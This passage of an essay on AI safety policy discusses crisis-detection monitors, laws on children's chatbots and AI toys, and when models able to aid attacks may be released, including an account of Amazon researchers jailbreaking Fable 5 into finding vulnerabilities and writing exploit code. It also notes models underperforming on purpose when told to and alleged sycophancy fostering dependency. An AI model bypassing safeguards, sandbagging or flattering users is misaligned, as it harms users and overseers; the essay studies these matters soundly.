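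As the 377 flagged messages suggest, the company has to both detect danger and decide what to do about each alarm, and most alarms will be false. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million conversations involve someone in real danger. A monitor that detects 90% of these will raise 9,000 true alarms and miss 1,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it will raise 99,900 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve will be right.

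Given those numbers, the company can show a helpline to every user it flags and stop the model from discussing methods with them. It can't sensibly call the police about all of them. Ending every flagged conversation could do harm too, since some users may be telling the chatbot something they have told nobody else.

A time limit, by contrast, is a deterministic safeguard. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that include limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Like a cap on refunds, a time limit doesn't make any single message safer, but it can keep a teenager from chatting all night, as long as the software knows his age and he doesn't open a second account.

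Restrictions also disadvantage children who use these tools well. While a broader New York bill on chatbots for minors awaited the governor's decision, the state's Business Council objected that it would in effect ban minors from "increasingly essential" technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That worry is fair for a homework assistant but weaker for a bot that plays a teenager's girlfriend.

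### Toys

In 2026 two states decided that AI chatbots in children's toys weren't acceptable for now. California's SB 867 puts a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The governor signed it in September. Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, mentions plush toys that explained how to light matches and where to find knives and pills, and discussed sexually explicit topics.

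New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children. Companies that break it face fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, as Kitson (2026) reports in *New York bans AI toys with chatbots for children*. The ban takes effect 90 days after signing, so shops can still sell the toys this Christmas (Slashdot, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*, 2026). A task force will study the toys' effects during the ban, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*.

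The worst-case test supports these bans even though a four-year-old who asks a teddy bear about matches isn't attacking anything. The toymaker still has to assume that some question will get a dangerous answer. A small child can't recognise a bad answer, and often no adult is listening. The toy's benefit is also modest compared with that of a reading tutor or a translation tool.

Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that lawmakers were also worried about children's privacy and emotional health. Better safeguards wouldn't resolve those concerns, but they would answer the objection about matches. A model could choose from a few thousand recorded lines that a person had approved, so the worst it could do is play a harmless line at the wrong moment. Such a toy would be duller, but I don't think any company has to build the more dangerous one just because it talks better.

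### Can consent excuse the harm?

OpenAI's argument about circumvention has some merit outside the courtroom. A user who works to defeat a safeguard seems more responsible for what follows than one who gets a bad answer by accident. If the answer hurts only the user who defeated the safeguard, perhaps he has accepted the harm.

A company often does no wrong to an adult who is harmed by what he tricks its chatbot into producing, such as a man who gets it to write a gruesome story and then sleeps badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended people's freedom to take risks that mainly affect themselves, using the example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the person doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows that crossing is risky, the choice is his. But Mill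 made an exception for children, and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

A refusal that explains the danger can serve as a warning, so an adult who rewords his request has some idea of the risk he is taking. But he hasn't accepted every risk. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn the highest safe dose of a drug knows that the company didn't want to tell him, but he hasn't agreed to be given a wrong number, which he may be unable to recognise.

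Mill's exceptions cover most of the people discussed here. A child can't give this kind of consent, and neither can someone in a suicidal crisis, however hard he worked to get an answer. The product may also have affected his judgement. The plaintiffs in the California cases allege that ChatGPT's stored memories, displays of empathy and tendency to agree with users made people dependent on it. If they prove that, OpenAI can't treat a choice made after months of such conversations as the user's alone.

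A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may break its terms of use, but that doesn't mean the user consents to being harmed. The violation may reduce the damages a court makes the operator pay. An operator that knows users regularly jailbreak its chatbot still needs better safeguards.

If companies had to prevent every harm that determined users could do to themselves, they might make their chatbots refuse to discuss overdoses with nurses or grief with widowers. People in crisis might be among those who lose most from such refusals.

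A user's consent may reduce the blame for a particular injury, but it shouldn't lower the deployer's estimate of the worst case for a product that anyone can open. Some users will be children and some will be in crisis, and the deployer usually can't tell which ones. Consent can count for more when the deployer controls who gets in. A fiction-writing tool that checks its customers are adults can reasonably allow much darker material than a homework helper, although an age check won't detect an adult in crisis.

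## Is it acceptable to release a model with dangerous knowledge if it can be jailbroken?

A shop can limit the harm a hostile customer does by limiting what its chatbot can do. That doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. The model doesn't need any tools to help someone who wants instructions for growing a dangerous virus or someone who wants an attack program, because the first will use his own laboratory and the second his own computer.

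The shop can still avoid the problem by having its chatbot choose from prepared replies. But a general assistant has to write freely to be useful, and an attacker who can't get dangerous information from the shop's chatbot can try the assistant instead. The decision therefore falls mainly to the developer, which trains the model and chooses who may use it.

### Two arguments for release

A developer can argue that its model couldn't give anyone serious help with a catastrophe even if it answered every question as well as it could (the inability argument). Or the developer can admit that the model could give such help, but argue that its safeguards make the help too hard to obtain (the safeguards argument).

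Developers usually start by checking whether a model has dangerous capabilities at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that the Forum's member companies set thresholds for these capabilities and test their models against them. A company adds safeguards once a model crosses a threshold and could enable serious harm without them.

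If we assume the model will comply with any harmful request, only the inability argument still holds, because it already assumes compliance. The safeguards argument relies on refusals, classifiers and monitoring, which skilled testers keep finding ways to bypass.

It's hard to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though. A low test score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. When the UK AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools around a leading model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Models can also do badly on purpose when told to, but the institute found no sign of a model planning this unprompted in more than 2,700 records of its tests. A developer should therefore test a copy without trained refusals, give it the best available tools, and leave a safety margin in case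 better tools appear.

Anthropic couldn't make the inability argument for Claude Fable 5. Its launch statement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, said that without safeguards the model's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". But the safeguards rely partly on the inability of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 hands risky requests to Opus 4.8, which doesn't reason well enough to complete them. An attacker therefore gains little by jailbreaking Opus 4.8, but can still get an answer from Fable 5 by getting past the classifier that redirects requests.

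### Marginal harm

Neither argument should count harm that an attacker could do just as easily without the model. What remains is the marginal harm:

marginal harm = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't.

The second term includes everything an attacker could do with search engines, textbooks and the other models he can reach, including free downloads.

The UK AI Security Institute measured part of this by asking people with no scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The model users' chance of success depends on how many people in the internet-only group succeeded. If 10% did, their odds were 1 to 9, and 4.7 times those odds is a 34% chance. If only 1%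 did, the same ratio gives 4.5%.

An attacker with a feasible protocol still has to get the materials and do the work. But the institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. So models do seem to help attackers, but nobody can yet estimate how many more attacks might result.

Marginal harm also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Someone who used a jailbroken model to find it before it was known could have attacked a huge number of systems. A model that finds the same flaw today adds little harm, because security scanners already detect it.

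A developer can abuse this reasoning. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each release a model that helps attackers slightly more than the last one. Each company can truthfully say that its model's marginal harm is small, because the baseline now includes the previous release, but together the ten models may have added a lot of harm. Developers should therefore also report how much their model helps attackers compared with the internet alone, as the institute did.

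### Can imperfect safeguards buy time?

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent access to a dangerous capability permanently. The cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly, so someone will eventually release one with poor safeguards or none. But strong safeguards on the leading models can delay access. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare.

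In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner favors using such buffers over trying to keep the technology away from bad actors indefinitely. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Controls on nuclear weapons, the obvious counterexample, were enforceable to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out, but models have no ingredient as scarce.

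How much the buffer helps depends on how long the preparation takes. If defenders start work when the capability first appears, then roughly

months exposed = months needed to adapt − months of buffer,

or zero if the buffer is longer. The institute put the lag between the best closed models and open ones that match them at four to eight months, using data from 2025. Take six. If companies need eight months to find and patch the flaws a new model could exploit, the buffer cuts their exposure from eight months to two. If a country needs five years to prepare for engineered diseases, the same buffer cuts its exposure only from 60 months to 54. The argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology.

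A good objection to this is that attackers can switch models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the weakest leading models therefore largely determine how safe everyone is. If a comparable model with poor safeguards is already on sale, there is no buffer.

The objection holds for anything a poorly defended model can already do. If Grok 4.5, which costs $58 to jailbreak, can explain an attack as well as Fable 5 can, Fable 5's safeguards only send the attacker to another model. That still has some value, because trying several models might get the attacker noticed. The safeguards matter for whatever Fable 5 alone can do. In June 2026 that seemed to include some hacking. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Such leads don't last long. By early July the Chinese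 security company 360 had announced a tool that it described as Mythos's equal, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026, to 12 American companies that ran important systems, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a single newer model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

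Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary, according to the interviews behind *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

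On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic didn't withdraw them. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

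Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. As the company understood it, the technique was little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks like this, developers could release almost no new ones.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. All eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By that account, the disputed outputs added about zero harm beyond what other models already made possible.

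Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but others reached it too. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Still, the finding covers only the outputs in one report and doesn't show what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable 5. The Washington think tank CNAS notes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's model card, that the UK institute had jailbroken the model for single exchanges within hours and for longer work as an agent within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

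The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. During ordinary programming, the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker reports of serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

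### Did the bypass cause the withdrawal?

The bypass triggered the withdrawal, but Anthropic's response to it was probably also a cause. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), adding that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another person, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

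But the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then learned of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of links to China. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that Amazon's finding was the last straw, though it notes that Amazon's executive chairman owns the Post.

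The order also points to a wider concern about what the underlying model can do. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use and which had fewer safeguards to begin with, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards wouldn't explain restricting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter never specified the military uses, and questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

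So the episode suggests that once a developer relies on the safeguards argument, any reported jailbreak calls the whole release into question, and there is no agreed way to decide whether it should. The episode is poor evidence that a minor jailbreak alone will get a model withdrawn.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informative, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

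- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak adds no marginal harm and the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewers add up the scores, and may raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had revealed an unknown flaw in very widely used software, even if the technique was unreliable.

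Going by Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would be a CJS-0 on this scale. That score seems fair for the outputs in the report, but a jailbreak's severity depends on what it could get the model to do, and the reported outputs show only what somebody asked for. If the same request would also get Fable 5 to find a flaw that no other model can, the test programs were too easy and the score is too low. Anthropic says Amazon's technique didn't expose any such ability. In general, a reviewer should try a new jailbreak on the hardest tasks the model can do before scoring it.

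CNAS proposes its own four criteria. Two of them, how widely a jailbreak works and how many people can reproduce it, closely resemble Anthropic's. The third is how dangerous the unlocked material is. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak lasts for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth is a useful addition because somebody planning a real attack usually needs help with many steps in a row.

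CNAS would also have government bodies reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. The response would depend on the jailbreak's severity, ranging from a patch for a mild one, to identity checks on users for a worse one, to cutting off public access for the worst. If a jailbreak gives many more people the means to attack hospitals' computers, for example, the government can also help hospitals defend themselves.

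Independent grading is the more important difference. The developer loses money if the grade is high, and in June the company that reported the jailbreak was also one of the developer's investors and customers. But a government can have its own disputes with a developer, so it should publish its grading criteria. The US administration reportedly finalised a framework for the most capable models in early August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

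### Releasing less

A developer that can't make the inability argument for the whole model can release less of it.

| Option | What an attacker gets if the model obeys him | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release with safeguards | Everything the model can do | Classifiers block some honest users |
| Fuller version for vetted users only | Nothing, unless he gets in through one of them | Small or unknown defenders wait or go without |
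| Removing dangerous material from training | Whatever the model learned or can work out anyway | Less help for people who defend against the same danger |
| Limited release for a few months | Nothing during those months | Everyone else waits |
| No release | Nothing, unless he steals the model | Everyone loses the benefits |

**Vetted users.** Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Companies hire experts to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these experts ask a model for the same things a criminal would. Anthropic uses classifiers to block this sort of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. The alternative is to give a less restricted version, such as Mythos 5, to organisations the developer has checked.

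Vetted users don't need a jailbreak, so the risk depends on who is given access. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of containing someone who misuses the model or lets an outsider in, independently of the others. With 12 organisations, the chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. With 200, roughly the number the Mythos programme had reached on paper by June, it is 87%. The argument over the South Korean firm was about this risk. Vetting works best when few organisations have access, but a short list leaves out many of the hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers who most need help finding flaws.

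Removing dangerous material from the training data directly supports the argument that a model is unable to cause harm, because a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. Removal may not reduce hacking skills by much, though, because hacking is mostly programming. A model that understands how software works can figure out how to break it without having read about attacks.

Suppose a new model scores 90% on a hacking test if it trains on everything, and 80% if the developer leaves out material about cyberattacks. The previous model scored 30%, so the new one is much better at hacking even without that material. Leaving out data may work better for biology, where an attacker needs particular facts that are hard to deduce. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this method can block harmful abilities and leave harmless ones intact, but says it isn't clear how precise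 or effective it is. But an attacker who finds the missing facts elsewhere can paste them into the prompt.

**Limited release.** At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, before its general release. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, according to the Center for AI Safety. A delay is most useful when the first users spend it fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for about two months before the public got Fable 5, long enough to patch many programs but not to replace the old equipment in a power station.

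**Not releasing the model** is the right choice when a fully compliant model would make it much easier to kill large numbers of people and attackers have no comparable model. That harm can't be undone, its victims never agreed to the risk, and a few months' delay does little to help people prepare for it. The safeguards argument isn't good enough here, even if breaking the safeguards takes an expert many hours, because one expert can break them and share the method.

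For hacking, safeguards can be enough to justify release even if they can be jailbroken. Defenders use the same abilities, companies can often restore damaged systems, and a few months of protection removes a real share of the danger. Herrera and Nolan report that officials insisted in June on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that standard, so applying it to every model would effectively ban the most capable ones. A better standard would consider how long the safeguards are likely to hold and what defenders will have fixed by then.

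VKTR reports that Anthropic treats biology and chemistry more strictly than most subjects, and routes most such requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. This is sensible, because it reduces how often Fable 5, the stronger model, answers them. But the classifier that routes the requests is probabilistic, so Fable 5 could still help with a dangerous request that the classifier misses.

### Open weights

Users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any monitor, so an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. For such a model, the worst-case assumption that it will comply with any harmful request is realistic.

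The developer therefore can't rely on safeguards and has to show that the model is incapable of causing the harm. The test also has to be stricter than for a model on the company's own servers, because an attacker can train his copy further on the material the developer removed and connect it to tools built after its release. The developer should expect improvements like the 10-point gain that the UK AI Security Institute got from better instructions and tools.

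A mistake in releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have downloaded, or add a classifier to every copy. By contrast, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter, and brought it back with a new classifier.

Open weights still have large benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, small companies can adapt it, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Most models probably add so little to what attackers already have that these benefits easily justify publishing them. The marginal harm is also small if an equally capable model is already free to download, although the warning about ten small steps applies especially here, because developers cannot withdraw weights once they are published.

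A model that would be more capable than any other open one is a harder case, because its developer can't argue that anyone could already download an equally capable model. A score on a hacking test doesn't establish how much damage a criminal could do with the model. The developer needs evidence of what attackers can do with a copy that has no refusals and has been retrained on any material left out of the original training. Without that evidence, the developer should keep the model on its own servers, where it can still improve the safeguards or switch the model off, and publish the weights once defenders have caught up.
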